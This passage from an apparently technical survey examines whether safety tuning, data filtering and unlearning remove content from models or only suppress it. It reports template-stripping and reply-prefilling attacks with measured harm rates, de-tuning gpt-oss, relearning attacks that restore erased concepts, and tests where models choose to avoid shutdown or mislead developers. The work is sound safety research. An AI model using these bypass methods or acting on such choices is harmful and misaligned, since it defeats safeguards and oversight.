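Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, tested that guess on models whose tuning data is public, mainly OLMo 2 13B, which had supervised fine-tuning on 939,000 examples. They generated a million texts from the opening chat marker and looked for the closest training example to each. They measured closeness with an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar vectors. The score is the dot product of the two unit-length vectors, so identical texts score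 1. They counted a text as memorised if it scored at least 0.95, a threshold they chose by reading examples.

In one case, OLMo 2 reproduced an arithmetic question from its training data with the same numbers and the same correct answer, but with different wrong options. The embedding score was 0.986. A standard measure that counts changed characters gave 0.699, below the usual threshold of 0.9 for a near copy. By that measure, OLMo 2 had memorised almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues estimate that counting changed characters misses at least nine in ten of the cases that embeddings find.

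To measure the chat marker's effect, they generated 1,000 texts with it and 1,000 from the start token alone. Each text's score was the best of 939,000 comparisons with the tuning data, and the scores averaged 0.892 with the marker and 0.857 without it, a modest gap. Both averages are below 0.95, so the average text resembles the tuning data without closely copying any one example. With so many comparisons, though, even text unaffected by tuning might score fairly high. Scores for text from OLMo 2's base model would show how much of the 0.857 is due to tuning. Earlier training also contributes, since OLMo 2 was much more likely to reproduce a tuning example if its pretraining or mid-training data contained similar ones.

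Retraining on the samples gives a better sense of how much information they carry. Barbero and colleagues tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on about 930,000 extracted examples, which they had filtered with Gemini 2.5. Compared with the same model tuned on the original data, it scored higher on school mathematics problems (78.5% vs. 73.8%), slightly lower on a broad test of knowledge (60.5% vs. 61.2%), and much lower on following precise instructions (50.3% vs. 66.2%). The filtering may have improved these results, but most of what supervised fine-tuning had taught the model could evidently be recovered from its own output.

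Samples generated from a chat marker are therefore good evidence about the tuning data but poor evidence about the base model's distribution, which also limits their use as evidence about safety. A classifier flagged less than 1% of Xu and colleagues' data as potentially harmful, but the data consists of everyday requests and their answers. A model could produce such data and still be very likely to continue a harmful document.

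### Removing parts of the template from a harmful request

Refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of the assistant's reply, so the markers that introduce the reply might matter a great deal. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* by breaking the chat template into its parts. They tested three small instruction-tuned models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of replies that a classifier judged harmful.

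| Model | Full template | No start or end markers | No role labels | Plain instruction format | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2 | 16.4 | 22.3 | 35.4 | 35.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 17.7 | 32.4 | 48.8 | 33.9 | 32.1 |

Llama gave harmful replies more often as more of the template was removed, and the request alone was nearly three times as likely to get one as the same request in the full template. Gemma's rate changed little. The test covered only 320 kinds of harmful behaviour, with five versions of each, so chance could account for much of the difference between 11.6% and 14.5%. Qwen was most vulnerable when only the role labels were missing, and became safer when the rest of the template was also removed. A partial template may be less like Qwen's training data than plain text, which was very common in pretraining.

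Switching from the chat template to the plain instruction format had less effect on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests. Llama's rate rose from 26.7% to 35.2%, Gemma's from 16.0% to 19.9%, and Qwen's from 36.3% to 44.9%.

The models' caution thus depends partly on the template, but much of it seems to remain when the template is removed. With the request alone, between 64% and 86% of replies on HarmBench were still not harmful. Some of those may not be refusals, because a model that receives a bare request might ramble or add more requests instead of answering, and the classifier would count that as harmless. Running the base models on the same bare requests would distinguish refusals from these other replies, but the study compares only tuned models. The tests also use only requests, so they don't show how the models would continue a harmful passage in an ordinary document.

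### Why tuning changes unformatted text

If tuning affected only text in the chat format, a researcher could recover the base model's distribution simply by leaving the format out. The way training changes the weights makes this unlikely. Suppose one step of training raises the probability of an answer A to a question Q. It moves the weights by η ∇ log p(A | Q), where η is the step size and the gradient is taken with respect to the weights. For any other text u, the log-probability then changes by approximately

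η ∇ log p(A | Q) · ∇ log p(u)

Barbero and colleagues use this formula, with the question Q as the other text, to suggest how a model could memorise questions that its training never scored. The same reasoning applies to a news report or a harmful passage. The change is zero only if the two gradients are at right angles, which is unlikely to be exactly true when the same weights process both texts. The product can have either sign, so we can't tell from the formula whether tuning makes a given passage more or less likely.

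Barbero and colleagues also studied Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model made from base Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on mathematics and reasoning problems. This training rewards correct answers, not prediction of the questions. The model still reproduced some training questions word for word, and many training questions became more probable than they had been under the base model. For some, the probability rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, a factor of a million.

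Budathoki and colleagues test more directly whether the effects of training in the chat format extend beyond it. They trained the same three models further on harmless instructions, using a larger model's predictions as a guide. The examples used the chat template in one version and the plain instruction format in the other. The table shows the percentage of SORRY-Bench requests that each model fulfilled without the chat template.

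| Model | Before | After training in chat format | After training in plain format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.2 | 54.4 | 50.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.9 | 71.5 | 41.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 44.9 | 54.1 | 57.7 |

Training in the chat format made all three models less safe outside it. It reduced Gemma's safety in the plain format far more than training in the plain format did. The effect was weaker on HarmBench, where training in the chat format raised the rates of harmful responses outside it by 5 to 10 percentage points.

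The influence was much weaker in the other direction. Training in the plain format changed the models' SORRY-Bench rates with the chat template by no more than about 3 points. Llama's HarmBench rate was an exception, rising from 12.2% to 29.8% with the full template, but only to 17.5% without the start and end markers. Such a large difference from a small change in format is a reason not to rely on any single figure here.

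Budathoki and colleagues suggest that harmless training in the chat format makes refusals rarer by weakening their link to the role markers. That can't be the whole explanation, since refusals also became rarer in tests with no role markers. They also computed a direction in each model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. After training in the chat format, its cosine similarity to the original direction was between 0.53 and 0.75, compared with 0.97 or more after training in the plain format. If a model uses the same direction to recognise harmful requests in both formats, disturbing it would weaken refusals in both.

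These models are small, and the training adjusted only a limited set of added weights. Full instruction tuning changes every weight and usually lasts much longer, so it has at least as much opportunity to alter a model's plain-text output. One sign that it does is that tuned models predict people's behavior in psychology experiments less accurately than untuned models.

An image diffusion model's null prompt is easier to protect than a language model's behavior on plain text. The null prompt is one fixed input, so a method such as SPEED can preserve how the model handles it, and unprompted samples from the edited model stay close to the original's. Plain text can be any of countless inputs, all of which pass through the same weights as chat, and no short list of constraints could preserve the language model's behavior on all of them. Unprompted samples from a tuned language model come from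 those tuned weights, so their similarity to the base model's output has to be measured.

### Turning gpt-oss back into a text generator

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 only in its tuned form, which reasons step by step before it answers. Within two weeks, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and researcher at Meta, published a modified version that writes generic text. According to VentureBeat (2025), Morris first tried and failed to get past the tuning with prompts. He then reasoned that if most of what the model had learned in pretraining was still in its weights, a small update might recover it.

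Morris's model card, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, puts that update at about 60 million parameters, or 0.3% of the model's 21 billion. He trained them to predict around 20,000 ordinary web documents, which contain at most about 200 million tokens, thousands of times fewer than a typical pretraining run uses. The modified model continues a simple quiz question with more quiz questions, as a base model might, and responds to a greeting with what looks like a blog comment. VentureBeat also reports that it gives answers the original would refuse to give.

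Morris described this as reversing the alignment part of training. After criticism, he clarified that he had recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", not its weights. Even that may not be true, depending on what the extra training did.

The base distribution may still have been there, with the update only making it accessible again. The small amount of training supports this view, since a model could not learn English or general knowledge from scratch from 20,000 documents. Better evidence is that when Morris tried excerpts from six copyrighted works, the model reproduced passages from three of them word for word. A small sample of web pages is unlikely to have contained those passages, so the model had probably retained them from its original training. However, this does not show that it retained the base model's distribution, because a model could keep every fact and quotation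 from pretraining and still lose information about how often each kind of text occurs.

The other reading is that the new training taught the model to write like the web again, and that the output resembles a base model's because the training documents resemble a base model's training data. Training to match web documents would have pushed any model towards them, whatever had happened to its original distribution. The 0.3% is also sixty million parameters, enough for a small language model, which leaves plenty of room to learn the style and subject matter of web pages.

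The modified model kept most of what tuning had taught it about conversations. It still works with the original chat template, though somewhat less well, and a model that had really returned to its state before tuning would not be expected to handle that template correctly. It also sometimes replies like a polite chatbot when the text looks like a dialogue, but this is weak evidence because many true base models do the same. Morris's update seems to have changed mainly what the model does with unformatted text, in effect lowering the probability q that it treats a text as a conversation.

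Both readings could be true, because the update could have made old knowledge accessible while also teaching the model which kinds of text are common on the web. Separating the two effects would require the original base model, which OpenAI has not released. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can measure the "error" Morris mentions, which is the difference between his model's distribution and the original's. Researchers could instead repeat the experiment on a tuned model whose base version is public, and check whether the result is closer to that base model than to the new training documents. VentureBeat reports that Morris planned to extend the work to models such as Qwen, which would allow this comparison.

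Knowledge of hazardous biology offers another possible check on whether the original base model's distribution has been recovered. OpenAI reports in the *gpt-oss* model card that it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data. If the filter worked, the base model contained little of this knowledge, and a faithful recovery of its distribution should contain equally little.

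## Removing content from training data, and retraining as a test

OpenAI's filtering of hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss is an example of the most direct prior edit, which is never to teach the model the content. Suppose the full training data has the distribution p₀(x), and a filter removes each example x with probability f(x). A model that learns the remaining data perfectly has the distribution

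p₁(x) = p₀(x) · (1 − f(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The factor 1 − f(x) applies to the examples themselves, whatever prompt or context goes with them, so the content becomes rarer under every prompt and with none. TILDE's target has the same form, but TILDE has to push a finished model towards it using a few dozen prompts. Filtering avoids that step. In exchange, the developer has to decide what to exclude before an expensive training run begins, and then find it among a huge number of documents or pictures.

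### Filtering biology from a language model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning facts about dangerous pathogens, using fairly harmless facts as a proxy for hazardous ones. Their filter has two stages. A blocklist of 6,178 technical terms flags documents containing at least two of them, and a small classifier then decides which flagged documents to remove. About 92% of documents passed the blocklist and skipped the classifier, so the full filter added less than 1% to the computation for training. In one test, the blocklist flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The classifier returns many of the irrelevant ones to the training set.

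They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion formed a separate stage with more scientific and instructional text. For some models, they filtered the data with the blocklist alone, which removed 8% to 9% of documents. For others, they added the classifier in one or both stages.

The researchers tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they gave the model one answer at a time and compared the probabilities it assigned to each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on both tests and the average score on four general benchmarks.

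| Filter, main stage | Filter, last stage | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist | Both | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Both | Both | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Both | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

When answers were scored separately, every filtered model scored at about chance. General scores moved by less than two points, mostly upwards. But the unfiltered model scored only 36.3%, 11 points above chance, so the filters had little knowledge to remove. A larger model might piece together more from the documents a filter misses.

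O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering training data with circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that fine-tunes a model so that its internal activity on harmful text no longer resembles the original. Without further training, the two approaches did about equally well. The researchers then trained all the models on scientific papers about the proxy subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the models with post-training safeguards.

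The researchers also trained the same models on encyclopedia text unrelated to pathogens, a gentler test that separated the two approaches even more clearly. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their proxy knowledge, but the filtered models' scores did not change. The encyclopedia text could not have taught the missing facts, so the circuit-broken models must have retained them.

### When the prompt supplies the information

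A model trained on filtered data can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the abstracts. Both the filtered and unfiltered models answered well when given the abstracts. Models learn to find answers in a passage from all kinds of text, so filtering out one subject would not remove that skill. A model with a search tool could therefore make up for much of what it never learned, although a person could usually run the same search.

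Circuit-broken models did badly on these questions even when the prompt contained the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes the subject wherever the text comes from. The two safeguards therefore protect against different things. Models with both resisted worked examples in the prompt and direct manipulation of their internal activity better than models with only one. Neither safeguard, alone or combined with the other, withstood further training together with a supplied passage.

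This limit of filtering could be useful on a hosted service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect the model to a database of the excluded knowledge for trusted users only.

Some ways of filtering a subject out of training data make it easier to train a model to refuse questions about that subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from training as a harmless test case, then trained the models to refuse medical questions. Models trained with individual medical words removed refused these questions twice as often as unfiltered models, without refusing more ordinary requests. Models trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the word-filtered models did not need to know medicine to recognise medical questions, because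 they only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. These models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train them to refuse one branch of medicine and discuss another.

### How much protection filtering buys

Removing whole documents leaves behind medical passages in documents about other things. Even small amounts of text can matter, since GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford therefore compared document filters with token filters, which replace each medical word with a placeholder and skip it in training. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered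 model trained with 1/30 of the computation. Both filters became more effective as models grew.

Rathi and Radford also measured how much training on medical text it took to bring each model back to the unfiltered model's level. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal activity on the unwanted subject towards a random direction. For the largest model, undoing token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a much wider gap between document filtering and a post-training method, so the advantage of filtering depends heavily on the filter and on the measure of recovery.

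Filtering also gives the model no signal about how to treat the excluded subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added such a signal in *DETER*. They filtered out medical documents, but every 50 training steps they used some of them for a step of gradient ascent, which makes the model worse at predicting those documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on before it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model. The last column shows how much worse the largest models became at biology questions, measured by the rise in loss on the correct answers.

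| Method | 113M parameters | 521M | 1,030M | Biology loss, 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 | +0.44 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 | +1.01 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | +1.13 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 | +0.59 |

At the largest model size, adding gradient ascent made recovery take 20 times as many tokens as document filtering alone, and it harmed performance on biology less than token filtering or RMU did. Gradient ascent had badly damaged unrelated concepts when applied to a finished image model. Here, ordinary training continues between the gradient ascent steps, which may repair some of the damage.

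All these numbers are small in absolute terms. Document filtering was undone after 100,000 tokens of retraining, about the length of a short novel, which is too little text to learn medicine from. A model can get better at predicting medical papers just by picking up their style and vocabulary, so this measure probably makes medical knowledge seem to return faster than it does. When retraining ended, the model trained with gradient ascent still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered model, but the token-filtered model had caught up with the document-filtered one.

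In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models on protein sequences instead of text and left out viral proteins. This made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins, with larger models affected more, but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. Further training on the excluded sequences restored the lost performance and cost no more than about $80 for the largest, 3-billion-parameter model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full run of the retraining in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

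That estimate assumes that someone already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining the text to be the main obstacle, because the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous material would be harder to collect. Filtering therefore protects best against people who lack both the knowledge and a good collection of documents about it, and much less when the excluded material is easy to download.

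### Adding data about how AI systems behave

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small share of documents. Tendencies, such as producing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests, don't depend on particular facts. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text sometimes left models easier to manipulate.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed a tendency mainly by adding data. Web text contains many stories and discussions of AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and they tested whether models trained on it learn to behave the same way. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different versions of the same corpus. One version left out most discussion of AI. Two others added computer-written articles, stories and papers, amounting to about 1% of the text, about AI systems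 in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one version and well in the other.

Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or misleading the developers. The researchers generated thousands of documents for each of 2,671 questions and none for another 1,503, which came from different sources. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any instruction tuning.

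| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51 | 40 |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. For the questions with matching documents, adding examples comes close to teaching the answers. The fall from 40% to 6% on the other questions is better evidence of a general change, though those questions have the same two-choice format and cover similar risks.

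All the models then went through the same instruction tuning, with supervised examples followed by direct preference optimisation. When told in the system prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Tuning narrowed the gap between them from 36 points to 25, so most of it remained. The safety examples in the tuning data mainly concerned misuse, such as dangerous or toxic requests, rather than deception or power-seeking, so more relevant tuning might have narrowed the gap further.

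Surprisingly, after tuning, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI systems chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that tuning can correct a behaviour more easily when the model has already learned to represent it, in which case a worse prior would not always lead to a worse assistant.

Developers may be able to use this method without retraining from scratch. Models given good examples only in the last 1% of training made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after tuning, compared with 13.2% for models given about ten times as many throughout training. The models with good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability. Some of that difference could be chance, because each version was trained only once.

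Under the persona selection model, the added documents change how a model predicts an AI character will behave, before any tuning selects that character. Two-choice questions can't show whether the models would behave better over a long task, and models of this size are too weak for a realistic test.

### Image models trained on filtered data

The developers of the image model Stable Diffusion 2 also filtered their training data, removing the images that an automatic score rated most likely to be explicit. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports that later work showed the models could still produce sexually explicit pictures. This could be because the filter missed some explicit images, or because the models combined things they learned from permitted ones.

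Missed images matter more than their number suggests. In the three-picture model, suppose a filter catches 94% of dog pictures. This multiplies a dog's probability by 0.06 relative to the other pictures, whatever the prompt. Unprompted dogs fall from 20% to 1.5%. With the prompt "dog" they fall only from 80% to 19%, and at a guidance scale of 2 from 98.4% to 78%. (A real network might learn a concept poorly from so few examples, so these figures are probably too high.)

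That 94% is the best rate among the more than 20 automatic methods Creţu and colleagues tested for detecting children in training images. They were evaluating a proposal to remove all images of children so that a model could not combine children with adult sexual content. For ethical and legal reasons, they tested their filtered models only with a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. A user needed only a few more attempts to produce these pictures than with an unfiltered model. Further training could bring the concept back even after perfect filtering. They conclude that current filters give limited protection when a company keeps the weights private and none when it releases them.

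The filter also affected harmless pictures. The models had more trouble drawing playgrounds, and prompts for "woman" or "mother" were less likely to produce young women. A broader filter avoids the problem of combination, but it prevents the model from drawing many more harmless pictures. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model, by Nichol and colleagues, whose training data contained no people. Its developers could not get it to draw people.

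*Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison, between networks trained from scratch on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and networks trained only on the 131 dog-like ones, with the other 869 treated as restricted. When prompted for a restricted class, a model with a Stable Diffusion design produced it 67% of the time if trained on all the classes and 2% of the time if trained on the filtered set. Filtering with accurate labels can therefore be very effective at preventing prompts from producing restricted content. These conditions are unusually favourable, though, because pictures of dogs contain few of the parts that make up a truck or a church.

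The restricted pictures had also helped the model draw dogs. Without them, a measure of realism fell from 0.63 to 0.54, and one of variety from 0.68 to 0.57. In a newer transformer design, variety fell from 0.71 to 0.56 but realism rose from 0.69 to 0.76, so only variety fell in both designs.

To keep this benefit, Sundara Rajan and colleagues trained on all the pictures but gave the restricted classes their own attention layers, which they removed afterwards. In the Stable Diffusion design, the remaining model produced no restricted classes on request and kept its variety on dogs, at 0.70. They hypothesize that removing these layers weakens the link between words and the restricted concepts, which would make the removal a conditioning edit. However, the remaining weights had also been trained on the restricted pictures. When given restricted prompts, this model produced images that covered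 25% of the variety in real restricted pictures, compared with 9% for the model trained without them, which suggests that the remaining weights still hold some of the restricted content.

In a small experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained a version of their model on handwritten digits in which 0 to 4 were always thin and 5 to 9 could be thin or thick. The model then drew thick versions of 0 to 4, which it had never seen. This shows why filtering one combination out of the training data can fail when the data still contains both parts. Their design encourages this kind of transfer, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary models do it.

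### Retraining as a test of what remains

Filtered models are also useful for judging edits to models that are already trained. A relearning test trains an edited model further on the content the edit targeted and measures how quickly the model relearns it. If the edit left most of the content in the weights, a little training might restore it. *Lost but not erased* (2026) calls this faster relearning "savings" and reports it in speech models that learned one language, switched to another and then returned to the first.

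Speed means little without a comparison. If T is the amount of training needed to reach a chosen score, the savings are

1 − T(edited) / T(never learned)

where the second model is as similar as possible but never learned the content. Suppose an edited model recovers in 50 steps. If the comparison model takes 1,000 steps, the savings are 95%, which is strong evidence that something remained. If it takes 60, they are only 17%, and the edited model had little advantage.

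In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) retrained Stable Diffusion models from which ESD or UCE had erased one of ten objects or one of five painting styles. They retrained each model either on a few pictures of the erased concept or by reversing ESD's training rule, so that the target moved towards the concept. The table gives the average percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object.

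| Erasure method | Before erasure | After erasure | Retrained on pictures | Retrained with reversed ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9 | 0.5 | 47.0 | 76.7 |
| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 58.3 | 48.8 |

Restoring one of the objects took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card. Liu and Zhang conclude that both methods suppress concepts without eliminating them. The result shows that the erasure is easy to undo, which is what matters for a model with public weights. It is weaker evidence that the concept was still in the model, because they did not also retrain a model that had never learned it.

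That comparison matters especially for the retraining on pictures, which uses DreamBooth, a technique for teaching a model new subjects from a few examples. Some results look like new learning, since the ESD models' similarity to the requested painting style averaged 0.67 after retraining, three times the original model's 0.22. DreamBooth could also make a model worse at producing its subject. Golf balls still appeared in 68.5% of images after the UCE edit, but in only 15% after retraining on pictures of golf balls.

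The reversed ESD training has a different problem. Its target amplifies the difference between the predictions with and without the concept's name. After ESD has successfully erased a concept, this difference points away from the concept, so amplifying the difference would strengthen the erasure. The nearly complete recovery therefore suggests that the predictions came from the original model. The paper's notation implies this too, although its discussion refers to signals within the erased models. If the predictions did come from the original model, the training itself reintroduced the concept, and could perhaps have taught it to a model that never had it.

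Mandal and Gottwald (2025) included the missing control in *UNO*. They used their own unlearning method to remove a class of images from generative models, then compared how quickly the edited models and a control retrained only on the other classes could learn the removed class. For handwritten digits, the edited model learned it more slowly than the control. For photographs of faces, the edited model learned it faster, which indicates that the edit had left some of the content in the weights. The same method can therefore appear to succeed on one dataset and fail on another. The 2026 inversion tests that recovered erased concepts from newer image architectures involved no retraining, so they don't measure relearning speed.

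Slow relearning does not prove removal either. Glarou and Jaggi's models had processed some of the excluded medical documents during gradient ascent, yet they needed up to 20 times as many tokens to recover as models that had never seen those documents. Gradient ascent had evidently made the models harder to train on medicine, beyond the effect of any missing knowledge. A relearning test measures how easily training can restore the content, which depends on more than how much of it remains.

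Fast relearning also doesn't show that an edit affected only the conditioning. An edit that leaves the model almost no chance of producing the content under any prompt is a prior edit, even if a few training steps would bring the content back.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Training a separate large language model from scratch as a control is usually too expensive. Deeb and Roger (2024) found a way to avoid this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They start from a strict definition of removal, under which the weights should carry no trace of which answer was true. Formally, the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) between the weights after unlearning, U(θ), and the answer to a question, Y, should be zero. For example, if the World Health Organization had begun in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights should be the same apart from chance variation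 in training.

To test this, they apply an unlearning method to a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, then retrain the model on some of the facts and test it on the rest. Because the facts are unrelated, any accuracy above chance on the tested facts must come from information still in the weights. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the tested facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining.

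The three unlearning methods tested, mainly on Llama 3 8B, were RMU, training on wrong answers, and a form of gradient ascent. For facts from pretraining, retraining restored at least 88% of the original accuracy with all three methods, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to other abilities. Guessing inflates this rate somewhat. If the original model got 70% of four-choice questions right, a model that knew nothing would still get 25% right by guessing, for a recovery rate of 25/70, or about 36%. But 88% is far above that, so most of the information had survived.

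Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then tried to remove them. Unlearning seemed to remove these more thoroughly than facts learned in pretraining. Studies that add artificial facts and then delete them may therefore overstate how well a method would work on the knowledge developers want to remove.

Later results vary. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that gradient ascent reduced a model's score on the target material from 78.9 to zero, and retraining brought it back to 78.2. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a more durable method. After it had removed five topics, retraining on two of them for 1,000 steps recovered only 9 of 60 answers about the other three. The paper also found that the method was still vulnerable to some retraining on harmless text. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applied Deeb and Roger's test to versions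 of a model that had forgotten the material equally well before retraining. The paper's added training step consistently reduced how much retraining recovered, so models that give the same answers can still differ in how much of the material they retain.

A low recovery rate can also mean that the researchers chose the wrong text for retraining. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared text that resembled the forgotten documents in sentence structure with text that resembled the test questions. The first kind restored almost everything after about 24 steps, and the second had a much weaker effect. Recovering a fact is good evidence that the weights contained it, but failing to recover it is stronger evidence that it was absent when researchers have tried several kinds of text.

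## When editing only the conditioning is enough

The bypass argument assumes that someone can run the model on inputs the edit does not cover. Whether anyone can depends largely on how the developer offers the model. The table shows who controls three of these inputs under four common arrangements.

| Kind of access | Null prompt | Chat template | Starting noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, text only | Provider | Provider | Provider |
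| Hosted, text and pictures | Provider | Provider | Provider, though an uploaded picture can replace part of it |
| Raw text or the start of a reply | User, if raw text is allowed | User, at least in part | None in a language model |
| Downloadable weights | User | User | User |

### Hosted services

On an image service that takes only typed text, the provider's software draws the starting noise, sets the guidance scale and supplies the null prediction. Some services let users choose a seed, a number that fixes the random draw, but every seed gives ordinary noise. Users can't enter noise computed from a picture, so the inversion tests have little bearing on this kind of access. The completion probes have little bearing on it either. A user might submit a blank prompt, but the provider can reject it.

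Users still control the wording of their prompts, and adversarial prompts can bring erased content back. Researchers usually use a model's weights to search for such prompts, so users of a hosted model, who can't see the weights, would probably succeed less often. However, a prompt found on a public model may also work on a hosted one.

Rewording a request can defeat a chatbot's refusals too. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models against 56 known techniques for disguising a harmful request. One technique succeeded every time against four of the models. A conditioning edit therefore has to cover far more than the obvious requests, even when users can reach the model only through text. But the provider can also screen prompts and outputs, limit repeated attempts and correct the edit when someone finds a gap.

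A service that edits uploaded pictures gives users more control. Some systems add noise to the picture and have the model complete it, much like the completion probe that often brought back objects UCE or ESD had erased. Other systems give the model the picture as a second kind of prompt, and an edit that covers only words may not affect how the model uses the picture. In both cases the picture itself can supply much of the unwanted content, and no edit to the model's prior can prevent that.

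### Writing the start of the reply

Some language-model services let users send raw text without a chat template, or write the first words of the model's reply. Programmers use these features to complete code or to force a particular output format, but the features also give users control over the tokens that refusals depend on most.

Li and colleagues measured the effect on 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters. They wrote a short text encouraging the model to comply with a harmful request, and put it either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the reply. When the models answered without reasoning first, placing the text in the user's message raised the average rate of unsafe responses by at most 5 percentage points, while placing it in the reply raised the rate by 41 points. The 41-point increase multiplied the rate by 3.4, which implies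 a rise from about 17% to 59%. In the most extreme case, the rate for ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct went from 0.6% to 96.5%.

The comparison is informative because the added words were the same and only their position relative to the template's markers changed. Like Qi and colleagues, Li and colleagues blame safety training that rarely teaches models to question text already in their own reply. They also offer a mathematical argument, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment because it assumes that the last few tokens receive nearly all the model's attention, which would leave almost none for the request.

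Reasoning before answering helped some models recover. On one set of requests, 35.2% of gpt-oss-120b's responses were unsafe when it answered without reasoning, and none were when it reasoned first. The scoring counts a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer is unsafe, which makes reasoning models look worse than they might to a user. For nine reasoning models on SORRY-Bench, the classifier flagged 32.5% of whole responses but only 16.6% of final answers when the text was in the reply. It flagged 8.5% of final answers when the text was in the user's message. Putting the text in the reply instead of the user's message therefore roughly doubled the rate of unsafe answers in this test, a smaller effect than the whole-response figure suggests.

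Li and colleagues ran a similar test on seven commercial models, one of them through two interfaces. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Model | No added text | Text added to the reply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, raw completion | 40.6 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat | 1.7 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.5 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.8 | 83.9 |
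| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 1.2 |

The first column of results, where no text was added, matters most for distinguishing conditioning from prior. DeepSeek's model was unsafe about 23 times as often through raw completion as through chat. On a second set of requests, the rates were 53.5% through raw completion and zero through chat. A conditioning edit tied to the chat format would produce this gap. Filters applied only to DeepSeek's chat service could also produce it, but DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, so researchers could check by running both formats themselves.

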